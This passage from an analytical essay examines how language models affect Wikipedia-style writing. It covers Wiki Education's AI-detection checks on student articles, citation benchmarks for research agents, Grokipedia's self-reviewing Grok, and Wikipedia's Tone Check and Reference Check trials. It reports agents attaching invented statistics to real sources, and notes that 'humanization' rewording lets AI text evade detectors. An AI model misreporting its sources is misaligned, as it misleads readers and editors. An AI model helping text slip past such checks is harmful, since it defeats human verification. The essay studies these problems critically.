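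Statements by Gemini 3 Pro conflicted with the human article about 8 percent of the time, and those by LangChain with GPT-4.1 about 25 percent of the time. Wikipedia may have been wrong in some of those conflicts. Bayer (2025), in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, asked ChatGPT 5 every day for a month to find an error in the featured article on Wikipedia's front page. Featured articles have passed a stricter review than Good Articles, but Bayer agreed that at least one reported error was real in 28 of the 31 articles.

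The model made mistakes too. Bayer found that the news story about *The Witcher 3* did mention *Terraria*'s 64 million copies in passing, so the *Terraria* citation discussed earlier was sound. A checker can easily miss such a mention when a source is mostly about something else.

### What Wiki Education found in student articles

Wiki Education's programs bring in about 19 percent of English Wikipedia's new active editors, so its records show what happens when ordinary newcomers use chatbots. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how the organization used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, to check the 3,078 new articles its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, about 6 percent, all created after the release of ChatGPT.

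About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles against their sources. More than two-thirds of the articles failed this check, and in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. The text usually looked fine until someone opened the source. Cleaning it up probably took far longer than the students had spent creating it.

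Wiki Education then began scanning participants' edits in near real time. In the second half of 2025, this produced 1,406 alerts, but only 314 concerned live articles. Most of the others came from early exercises and drafts. Pangram wrongly flagged bibliographies and outlines, which contain little continuous prose. It is much more accurate on ordinary paragraphs. When researchers tested it on student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT, it classified all of them as human-written.

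A text can also be partly a model's work. Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, considers Pangram very good at recognizing a few hundred words taken straight from a chatbot, but notes that real use ranges from small corrections to AI drafts that a person has largely rewritten. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of texts with only light AI edits, though such texts could have good citations.

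For this reason, Wiki Education uses Pangram to choose text for human checking and doesn't treat a flag as proof that AI wrote it. Its July 2026 update says that staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph that the claim summarizes. The text can return if the participant confirms every claim this way.

Wiki Education's *How do I respond to suspected AI edits and Pangram reports?* gives instructors a similar procedure for students who deny using AI:

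1. Open the source cited for a sentence or paragraph.
2. Look for the specific information. A source that is merely consistent with the claim doesn't count.
3. If the citation is too vague to check, ask the student for page numbers.
4. If every claim passes, let the student publish the text and report the flag as a false alarm.
5. If any claim fails, have the student rewrite the text without AI.

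It is sensible to have Pangram flag text and a person check it against the source. Verifiability doesn't depend on who wrote a sentence, and a person can determine whether the source contains a claim even when nobody can tell how the student wrote it. A mistaken flag takes up some of an honest student's time but doesn't permanently remove sound text. But unsupported text goes unchecked if Pangram doesn't flag it.

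By the first half of 2026, the share of student work that was flagged had fallen from its spring 2025 peak to just above 10 percent. Wiki Education credits its training and warnings, which are probably part of the reason, but some students may also have learned to avoid detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that more than 96 percent of AI rewrites got past both Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, after "humanization", which rewords text to look human-written. This rewording wouldn't fix a bad citation. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

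### The missing human baseline

Wiki Education's staff checked only the articles that Pangram had flagged, knew they had been flagged, and had no control group. In an online discussion of *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, one reader objected that unsupported citations had always been a problem on Wikipedia and asked how often they occurred in a control group.

The objection has real force against the figure of two-thirds, because it counts articles instead of claims. Suppose that each cited claim fails with probability *f*, that failures are independent, and that one failed claim is enough to fail the article. An article with *n* cited claims then fails with probability

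1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The volunteer Alaexis found a real problem in 2 to 5 percent of the Wikipedia references checked with a language model's help. If 5 percent of claims fail, and a single failed claim is enough to fail an article, an article with 25 claims has a 72 percent chance of failing. Decent human-written articles could therefore fail as often as the flagged ones did.

The more damaging finding is that nearly every cited sentence failed verification in most of the flagged articles. Even an error rate well above 5 percent couldn't produce that result. In the Wikimedia Foundation's small sample of claims from newcomers, only about three in ten of the sources that the researcher could judge gave no support at all. Human writers would have to be very bad to match the flagged articles, so the missing human baseline doesn't undermine Wiki Education's main conclusion, though it leaves the size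 of the difference unknown.

The best comparison of human and machine citations found the opposite. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes WikiCrow, a system that writes articles about human genes from scientific papers. WikiCrow wrote 240 articles on genes that already had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub. Experts then graded a sample of statements from both sets without knowing which set each statement came from.

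| Statements (percent) | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0 | 61.5 |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5 | 24.9 |
| Uncited | 3.5 | 13.6 |

The researchers attributed 12 of WikiCrow's unsupported statements and 26 of Wikipedia's to faulty reasoning, such as drawing too broad a conclusion. Most of the others probably had support in a source other than the one cited.

The two results are compatible because the text came from different processes. WikiCrow searches the literature, summarizes the relevant passages and writes from those summaries, while a student may paste in a chatbot's answer without opening any sources. Gene articles are also a narrow, technical part of Wikipedia, and the graders assessed only citations, so WikiCrow's lead is not evidence of due weight. But the experiment does show that human-written articles are not perfectly verifiable, and that a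 machine could already write more verifiable articles than some of them in 2024.

Wiki Education could get its own baseline by mixing flagged articles with a random sample of unflagged ones from the same academic terms, hiding the labels, and having staff count the claims that fail verification in each article. Fifty articles of each kind would be enough to detect a large difference.

### Citations by newer research agents

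The agents in the Wiki Live Challenge date from December 2025 or earlier, and models have advanced a great deal since. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, some of them newer, on research questions that required cited reports. A program checked whether each link worked, and an LLM judge decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table shows eight of the models.

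| Model | Link works (percent) | Page is relevant (percent) | Page supports claim (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

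Almost every link worked and most of the linked pages were relevant, but they supported the articles' claims far less reliably. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 lower than GPT-5.2.

The test is strict, which lowers all the scores. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and counts a claim as unsupported if the judge is uncertain. But the same rules apply to every model, so strictness alone doesn't explain why the newer models did worse.

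One likely cause is the amount of material a model has to keep track of. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make. With a limit of two, about 80 percent of each model's citations supported their claims. With a limit of 150, the share fell to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and 58 percent for Opus 4.6. Reports based on two calls probably contain few citations, so the 80 percent figures are rough, but support also declined between 10 and 150 calls. This is a problem for an encyclopedia because giving each view due weight requires reading widely.

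Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a range of 78 to 94 percent for citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 difficult research tasks, and reports a top score of 65 percent for citation quality on DRACO. The benchmarks use different tasks, judges and counting rules, so the difference between 94 percent and the Wiki Live Challenge's 67.6 doesn't show that agents have improved.

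Invented sources seem to be getting rarer. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented no citations when they searched for papers on how strongly certain molecules bind calcium. But the best of them, Opus 4.8, found an average of 54 percent of the papers that experts collected. Over five runs with the same prompt, this ranged from 37 to 74 percent. An agent can't give due weight to papers it didn't find, and because the results vary this much, an article's balance could depend on which run produced it.

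Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where citation errors arise in the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench. In these systems, one model searches, another takes notes and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Citation recall was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well for general quality as MS-Agent's, so a high quality score does not show that the citations are sound.

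The systems made few errors when they summarized one document at a time. In AI-Q, 4 percent of excerpts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62 percent of summaries that combined several pages and 71 percent of sentences in the research notes. But most of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator, which often dropped citations or used uncited information. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, the orchestrator commonly attached invented statistics to real sources.

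These figures depend on an LLM judge, which matched people's classification of the errors on 76 percent of 50 sentences. Based on them, Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple repairs to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the research notes, and the other added a sentence to its prompt telling it not to use uncited information. Each change raised citation recall from about 65 to 70 percent without lowering the quality score. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be partly chance, and nearly a third of the statements that needed support still lacked it.

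## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written and edited by a model

On Grokipedia, a language model writes the articles, checks them and decides which of readers' corrections to accept, whereas the research agents above wrote articles for people to judge. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the site on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles by its model, Grok, and presented it as a remedy for political bias in Wikipedia. The evidence so far is mostly discouraging. The rewritten articles are longer, harder to read and less well sourced than Wikipedia's, and their tone towards politicians depends more on the politicians' views than Wikipedia's does.

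### How Grok writes and checks articles

Musk said xAI had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", as Tuquero (2025) reports in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Grok had to search the public internet, correct mistakes and add context. xAI has disclosed little else about the process, and Grokipedia has no published definition of neutrality to compare with Wikipedia's.

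For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 articles, nearly all of Grokipedia at launch. About 56 percent carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia under its free license. The researchers split the articles into short passages and scored how close each was in meaning to the matching Wikipedia passage, with 1 for identical text. The average score was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the rest. Some articles without the notice also contain copied text, such as the one on India's Mejia power station, which repeats Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

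Grok rewrote articles on contested subjects most. The notice is missing from 93 percent of articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, compared with 44 percent of all articles. Articles that Wikipedia rates as Good or Featured are also more likely to lack it, which means that much of the rewriting replaced text that volunteers had reviewed closely.

Many articles carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok". The label means that the model responsible for the text also checked it, but a reader can't tell from it which claims Grok checked or what it checked them against. Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in one article with this label (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

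A model is poorly suited to catching its own misunderstandings. If 5 percent of the claims in a draft are false, an independent check that catches 80 percent of the false claims leaves 1 percent of all claims false. A checker that shares most of the writer's misunderstandings and catches only 20 percent of the false claims leaves 4 percent.

Grokipedia also sometimes cites Grok's own output. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok that people had shared on X, Musk's social network. One of these conversations is cited for a sentence in the opening section of the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. In it, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt, and Grok called the results "some solid, some speculative". A support checker would pass the sentence because the source contains the claim, even though the source is unreliable.

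### Suggested edits and the halt in review

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly. They select a passage, propose a change and cite sources, and Grok, the model that wrote the passage, approves or rejects the change. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026), an experienced Wikipedia editor who had submitted over 100 suggestions describes the process as trying to persuade the AI to change its mind. An editor who loses an argument on Wikipedia can instead bring in other people.

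Early decisions on suggested edits took a median of about three minutes. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) describes an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that Grok had become the main source of suggestions as well as the one approving them. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) found that Grok's own accounts had made 57.8 percent of the 225,496 suggestions it examined, which covered 34,519 pages.

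Before the halt, Grok approved 76.5 percent of the suggestions that the system had tagged as updates to information. DiResta and Robertson take this as a sign that junk had not overwhelmed the queue. This evidence is weak because the tag describes the kind of edit rather than its quality, and Grok itself decided which suggestions to approve. A better test would compare a sample of approved and rejected suggestions with their sources.

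Around April 24, 2026, decisions on suggested edits stopped without any announcement. DiResta and Robertson first suspected that Grok might be avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested adding a plain, well-documented fact, SpaceX's stock market listing in June. Neither their suggestion nor other users' requests for the same change got a decision. In early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the text of any of them.

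The problems may have started before the halt. After the halt, people submitted an average of 216 suggestions a week, or only about 3,000 by August, so most of the backlog was probably older. Grok's accounts had also stopped proposing edits, in stages, between March and mid-April.

The record of past decisions was also unreliable. A mass rewrite on March 14 apparently removed passages that had suggestions attached, and the log then showed many approved suggestions as rejected. The Tow Center had recorded ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. An approval rate for Grok calculated from the later log would therefore be wrong.

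Review resumed after about five months. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish report from September 30, says Grok is again rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions. Adair also dates the restart to late September. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), a study of the two encyclopedias' sources, notes that the review process has changed repeatedly since launch, so the early figures may not apply to the current system.

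### Length, readability and references

*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, is the most detailed comparison of the two encyclopedias' writing. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) is an earlier version of the same work. Press accounts of a "Trinity College Dublin analysis" also refer to this work, as Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) shows, so these sources are a single piece of evidence.

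Mohammadi and Yasseri started from the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles, excluded lists and pages about dates, and required at least 500 words of prose on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia. That left 17,790 pairs, downloaded in early November 2025. They scored each pair on eight measures of similarity in wording, meaning and style, then combined these into one score. The pairs fell into two groups: 34 percent were very similar and 66 percent were clearly different.

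| Average | Similar pairs: Wikipedia | Similar pairs: Grokipedia | Different pairs: Wikipedia | Different pairs: Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5,062 | 5,125 | 6,915 | 8,983 |
| Reading grade | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 16.9 |
| References per 1,000 words | 34 | 21 | 35 | 21 |
| Links per 1,000 words | 383 | 30 | 343 | 21 |

The reading grade is the Flesch–Kincaid score, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

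grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

If word length is the same, a gap of six grades means about 15 more words per sentence. The researchers extracted text from the two sites in different ways, which could distort the comparison, but the similar pairs have almost the same grade on both sites. The gap therefore seems to come from Grok's rewriting.

Mohammadi and Yasseri attribute the differences between Grokipedia and Wikipedia mainly to the rewritten articles, but Grokipedia has about 40 percent fewer references per word in both the rewritten and the copied articles. Tuquero found that Grokipedia's "Monday" article was a 96 percent match for Wikipedia's but had none of its 22 references.

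Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cites almost twice as many sources in total, which seems to contradict this. But their collection includes many subjects that have only short Wikipedia articles, which Grok expanded enormously. An article four times as long with 60 percent of the reference density has 2.4 times as many references, but fewer for each claim. That doesn't prove that the claims lack support, but it makes them harder to check.

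Grokipedia has also changed since these studies. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* reports that Grokipedia's articles on 1,394 politicians shrank from an average of about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2.

### Which sources Grokipedia cites

Grokipedia's sources are worse than Wikipedia's by the standards of Wikipedia's perennial sources list. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that "generally reliable" sources received 12.7 percent of citations on Wikipedia and 7.7 percent on Grokipedia, while "generally unreliable" ones received 2.9 percent on Wikipedia and 5.4 percent on Grokipedia. Blacklisted sources appeared in 0.6 percent of Wikipedia's articles and 5.5 percent of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times.

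Wikipedia has an advantage on a test that its editors wrote, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm, though not on this study. But a separate set of ratings gave a similar result, with high-quality sources making up 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's. Both sets leave most of the cited sources unrated. Grokipedia draws more on scholarship, which accounts for 19 of its 100 most-cited domains and two of Wikipedia's. Some of that difference comes from Wikipedia's preference for secondary sources.

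Mohammadi and Yasseri scored news outlets for political leaning and averaged the scores of the outlets each article cited. In the earlier version of their study, among the most-cited outlets in the rewritten group, Wikipedia's average was 31 percent left-leaning and Grokipedia's was 25 percent, on a scale where 100 is the extreme. Grokipedia's sources were therefore to the right of Wikipedia's but still leaned left. The rightward shift was strongest in religion, history, and literature and art, though many individual articles moved left.

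These scores are based on the political leanings of each outlet's social media audience, so they don't measure the content of a cited story or its use in the article. Neutrality also doesn't require an average of zero, since the reliable sources on a subject may not divide evenly between left and right.

### Did Grokipedia correct a bias?

Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some basis. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite research that found a modest left-leaning slant in Wikipedia's early political articles, though the slant later weakened. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* cites another analysis, which found that Wikipedia articles tended to associate right-of-center public figures with more negative sentiment. Negative wording can be fair if a person's record is bad, but a second encyclopedia with different editors could reveal what Wikipedia tends to leave out.

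*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* most directly tests whether Grok removed such a slant. It matches the 1,394 politicians, all members of governments between 2016 and 2023, with experts' scores for their parties' positions. Four models, including Grok, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favor). The table shows how much the average rating changed when a party scored one standard deviation higher on a position, with its other positions held constant.

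| Party position | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Economically right-wing | no clear effect | +0.22 |
| Supports equality for LGBT people | +0.08 | −0.10 |
| Committed to democratic norms | no clear effect | +0.12 |

In Grokipedia, Wikipedia's favorable treatment of socially liberal politicians turned into unfavorable treatment of about the same size, and a larger preference for the economic right appeared. If Grok had corrected Wikipedia's slant, these numbers would have moved towards zero. The paper also reports that ideology explains 22 percent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6 percent in Wikipedia's. Both figures are too high because the calculation also includes differences in strictness between the four judges.

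All four judges rated Grokipedia less neutral overall than Wikipedia. Even Grok rated a smaller share of Grokipedia's articles neutral (66 percent) than of Wikipedia's (70 percent). But the judges had no set of sources to compare the articles with, and nobody checked their ratings against human ratings. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a difference between the two encyclopedias than of how far either is from neutral.

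### What Grok adds, badly and well

Readers can judge Grok's own contribution by looking at the text that differs from Wikipedia's. Tuquero checked articles on science, music, economics and other subjects and found that new material often had no citation, cited a source that did not support it, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims. In the article on the Canadian singer Feist, Grok had added a claim that her father died in May 2021, citing a ranking of indie rock songs from 2017.

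PolitiFact gives no sample size or error rate, so its examples show the kinds of fault but not how common they are. It also had to withdraw one of them because it had wrongly faulted Grokipedia on the order of the Nobel ceremony.

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. It found that Grok largely kept the relations between the people and groups in a story but changed the evaluative language, putting more emphasis on conflict and moral judgement. A program that compared only the facts would miss most of these changes in framing.

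In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, the reporter Charlie Savage (2026) reports that his Grokipedia biography got the basic facts right and that Grok had found many useful and accurate minor details. But the article also contained serious falsehoods with a conservative slant, which he attributes to Grok's instructions.

Adair's account is similar, though less political. Grokipedia's article on him is 5,600 words long, compared with 700 on Wikipedia, and explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. It contains 32 errors, or one every 175 words. Only seven were details Grok seemed to have invented.

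A second article merged Adair with a baseball manager of the same name, who died in 2002. Checking each sentence against its source might not catch this error, because a page saying that Bill Adair managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 does support the same claim in the article. The checker must also detect that the article's other sources describe a different Bill Adair.

Adair nevertheless thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia. Wikipedia's article on Adair contains no errors, but it includes trivial events, underplays important ones and has no criticism of Adair's work. Grok is good at finding scattered details, and it can add context and balance. Among other critics, DiResta and Robertson found many thorough, well-structured articles, and Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred Grok's summary of the actress Ellen David's career to Wikipedia's long sentence listing films.

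These strengths suggest that a model could propose missing facts and sources for an editor to check and trim. Adair judged only one biography and is its subject, so the assessment of errors deserves more weight than the assessment of balance.

### The model's faults and the company's choices

Any company that uses a language model this way should expect unsupported additions, padding and confused identities. The student articles that Wiki Education checked also had bad citations, and Meta's small model padded its answers when its reward favored detail. Better models and separate checkers could reduce these faults, so future machine-written encyclopedias could have a lower error rate than Grokipedia had in 2025.

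Other failures had little to do with models' abilities. A program can block blacklisted domains with a simple lookup, and STORM already filtered its sources using Wikipedia's guideline. Excluding Grok's own conversations would be just as easy. xAI could have kept an accurate log and told contributors that review had stopped. It also chose to give readers no one else to appeal to, so all review ended when its system stopped.

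The cause of the political slant is harder to identify. It could be Grok's training, xAI's instructions or the sources that Grok retrieved. Grok rated Grokipedia lower on neutrality, which suggests that it can detect some of the slant when asked and makes the instructions a plausible cause. But a model may also write text that it would rate poorly in a separate review.

An experiment could separate these causes. Grok and another model would each rewrite the same Wikipedia articles twice from the same sources, once under xAI's instructions, which xAI would first have to release, and once under Wikipedia's policies. If both models' articles were slanted only under xAI's instructions, that would point to xAI's editorial choices. A slant that appeared only in Grok's articles, under both sets of rules, would point to the model.

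## Automatic checks and the AI text ban on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's software has none of the editorial power that xAI gave Grok. If a newcomer's edit lacks a citation or sounds promotional, the software asks them to reconsider but still lets them publish. In trials, these prompts got newcomers to add far more citations, but the trials didn't measure whether the citations supported the text. Wikipedia relies on a March 2026 rule to keep out text written by language models, and volunteers enforce it largely by hand.

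### Tone Check

An October 2024 analysis described on Wikipedia's Tone Check page found "peacock words", which are words of praise like "visionary", in 56 percent of edits in which newer volunteers added content to English Wikipedia. Other editors reverted (undid) 22 percent of the edits with peacock words, a rate about 7 percentage points higher than for edits without them. Most edits with peacock words still survived, so a tool that flagged every word on a list would annoy many people whose edits were acceptable.

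Tone Check uses a small model based on BERT instead. As a person types in Wikipedia's visual editor, the software sends the model the new text, the page title and the language, as the Wikimedia Foundation's source code shows. If the model's confidence score for a tone problem is high enough, a card appears beside the text. The person can decline and give a reason, or revise the passage with guidance from the card. Tone Check doesn't suggest new wording.

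The Tone Check model doesn't receive the cited sources, so it can't check whether they justify a strong word. Wikimedia Foundation staff tested an early version on about 300 edits, according to the Foundation's *Evaluate efficacy of Tone Check model output (internal review)*, and volunteers then reviewed it. After another round of testing, in which people tried to make the tool fail, the Foundation changed the card to make clearer that the model might be wrong.

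The model supports 17 languages. The Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Request* proposes adding others by collecting about 1,000 labelled examples in each. Each Wikipedia has its own rules about biased wording, so understanding the language isn't enough. Editions with detailed rules and well-organized examples will be easier to support, which puts small editions at a disadvantage.

### The Tone Check trial

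In September 2025, the Foundation began a randomized trial on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. It hypothesized that prompting inexperienced editors would reduce the share of their new content that others reverted for lack of neutrality. It mainly measured the share of edits published without biased language, the share that remained in place, and the share of people who finished an edit after it triggered the check.

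The Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* set out in advance how the team would respond to each result.

| Result | Planned response |
|---|---|
| People complete at least 20 percent fewer of the edits that trigger the check | Pause, then limit the number of prompts or redesign them |
| Reverts or blocks increase | Pause and look for patterns of abuse |
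| More edits are free of biased language and survive | Expand |
| More edits are free of biased language, but reverts also increase | Pause and examine the detector |
| Nothing changes | Pause and find out why |

The Wikimedia Foundation's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* covers September 8 to 22. In the test group, Tone Check appeared in 125 (9 percent) of the 1,377 published edits that added content. People completed 66.7 percent of the edits in which it appeared, compared with 68.3 percent of similar edits in the control group. This difference was far smaller than the 20 percent drop that would have paused the project.

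Editors dismissed the check at least once in 57 percent of the published edits where it appeared. Some of these dismissals must have been responses to false alarms, but nobody can tell how many from the dismissals alone. The trial plan estimates false alarms by counting the editors who say the prompt was irrelevant, but editors who have just used a promotional word like "visionary" are not the best judges of whether the prompt is relevant.

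Reverts fell by 5.3 percent on desktop computers and 19 percent on phones compared with the control group. With only 125 edits, these differences could easily be due to chance. If editors normally revert 20 percent of such edits, a 19 percent reduction is less than 4 percentage points, while the standard error for comparing two groups of 125 is about 5 points. When people revised their text after seeing the prompt, the revert rate was almost half that of the control group, but people who accept advice may be more careful writers anyway.

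The team considered lowering the model's confidence threshold so that the check would appear more often, but decided against it because changing the tool during the trial would have made the results harder to interpret.

After the final analysis, the Wikimedia Foundation planned to turn Tone Check on by default for inexperienced editors on the three Wikipedias in the week of March 23, 2026. The trial plan called for expansion only if the trial produced more edits that were free of biased language and stayed in place, so the decision implies that the team believed it had met that standard. By July, the check was on by default on all three, but the rollout to other Wikipedias was unfinished.

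### Reference Check

Reference Check is even simpler, and the evidence for it is better. If someone adds more than 50 characters to an article without a citation and tries to publish, the software asks for one. The person can add a source, or decline and choose a reason. The software doesn't use a language model or read the source.

Neisler (2024), in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, reports a trial on 11 Wikipedias from February 18 to April 4, 2024. It covered unregistered users and people with 100 or fewer edits, half of whom could see the Reference Check prompt. The hypothesis was that the prompt would improve their edits because more edits would include a reference or explain why there was none.

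The share of content-adding edits that included a new reference and survived for 48 hours was 19 percent in the control group and 42.4 percent in the test group, which was shown a prompt to add a reference. The overall revert rate fell by 8.6 percent. Only 6.6 percent of people dismissed the prompt by saying their text didn't need a reference. The main drawback was on phones, where people were 24 percent less likely to finish an edit when the prompt appeared.

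English Wikipedia ran its own trial from November 8 to December 8, 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* reports that, among surviving edits, the prompt raised the share with a new reference from 30.7 to 68.2 percent on desktop and from 2.8 to 48.9 percent on phones. The claim that the prompt makes people 17.5 times as likely to add a reference comes from the phone result.

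That ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone in the comparison group added a reference. It also covers only edits that met the conditions for the prompt. Figures for all edits that added content, whether or not the prompt appeared, are a better guide to the effect on the whole encyclopedia. The share of these edits that survived with a new reference rose from 22.0 to 47.8 percent on phones and from 60.5 to 70.6 percent on desktop.

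Such percentages could also rise because people without a source gave up. Completion did fall, from 94.0 to 87.6 percent on desktop and from 74.1 to 69.4 percent on phones. Multiplying the reported rates roughly shows what happened to every 100 edits that reached the point where the prompt would appear.

| Out of 100 edits | Desktop, no prompt | Desktop, prompt | Phone, no prompt | Phone, prompt |
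|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 94 | 88 | 74 | 69 |
| Published and not reverted within 48 hours | 71 | 68 | 42 | 46 |
| Of those, with a new reference | 22 | 47 | 1 | 23 |

The number of edits with references rose as well as the share, so people giving up can't explain the improvement. On desktop, there were about three fewer surviving edits in every 100. On phones, more edits survived even though people published fewer. The changes in survival are less certain than those in references, because they could be due to chance under the most cautious statistical model.

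None of this shows that the new references support the text. To guard against bad references, the trial plan called for the team to stop the rollout and look for ways to improve the sources if references and reverts both increased. But a revert is a weak test of a citation, because a reviewer may see a plausible link and never open it. A prompt that gets people to add a source in a hurry could even produce more citations that don't support the text.

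The plan was also more lenient than the one for Tone Check, because the team would still go ahead if Reference Check had no effect but did no harm. In February 2026, English Wikipedia became the last edition to get Reference Check, as Wikipedia's Tech News (2026) announced.

### False alarms in new edits and old articles

The next step is to check whether the source supports the claim, which the Foundation's prototype attempts. Such a checker is far more useful where violations are common, because its precision falls when they are rare. The table shows how a hypothetical checker that is right 90 percent of the time on both supported and unsupported claims would perform on 1,000 citations if 5 percent were unsupported and if 25 percent were.

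| | 5 percent unsupported | 25 percent unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citations flagged | 45 of 50 | 225 of 250 |
| Sound citations wrongly flagged | 95 of 950 | 75 of 750 |
| Total flags | 140 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 75% |

In general, if a share *b* of the citations is unsupported, the checker's precision is

precision = 0.9*b* ÷ (0.9*b* + 0.1 × (1 − *b*))

Precision reaches 50 percent when *b* is 10 percent. Below that, most flags are wrong.

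The two columns roughly match two real situations. Alaexis found genuine problems in 2 to 5 percent of Wikipedia references, while a quarter of the 51 newcomers' claims in the Foundation's sample had no support from their source. Both figures are rough, but the difference is large enough to matter. A sweep of a million existing citations at the lower rate would produce 140,000 flags, 95,000 of them false. Volunteers would have to open the source for each flag and would probably start ignoring the tool long before they finished.

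Flags on new edits are also easier to check. The person who added the citation is still there and may have the source open, so checking takes them a minute. For a citation from 2011, a volunteer might have to find a copy of an out-of-print book. False alarms are still a problem for newcomers, because each prompt is another point at which they might give up. This is why the Foundation closely tracks whether people finish their edits in its trials.

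A sweep could work with a more cautious checker. Suppose it catches only 60 percent of unsupported citations but wrongly flags just 1 percent of sound ones. In the collection with 5 percent unsupported, it would catch 30 and raise about 10 false alarms, for a precision of 76 percent. It would miss 20 bad citations instead of five, but most of the citations volunteers reviewed would be bad ones. So for old articles, a low rate of false alarms matters more than overall accuracy.

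The Wikimedia Foundation's Revise Tone feature uses the same model as Tone Check to find passages in existing articles that may sound unencyclopedic, and offers them to newcomers as practice. According to the Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task*, newcomers in a trial on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias had a 38.7 percent higher completion rate for this task than for the usual copyediting task, with no drop in the quality of their edits. Revise Tone became available to everyone on those four editions in July 2026.

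A person decides whether each passage needs changing, but a newcomer may trust the model's suggestion too readily and weaken wording that the sources justify. A higher completion rate shows that people like the task better, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the right passages.

### The guideline of March 2026

While the Foundation was building prompts for people, volunteers were dealing with machine-written text. In August 2025, English Wikipedia gave administrators the power to delete certain obviously machine-written, unreviewed pages without the usual week of discussion. In November, editors adopted a guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using language models to create new articles "from scratch". The guideline didn't cover adding machine-written paragraphs to existing articles.

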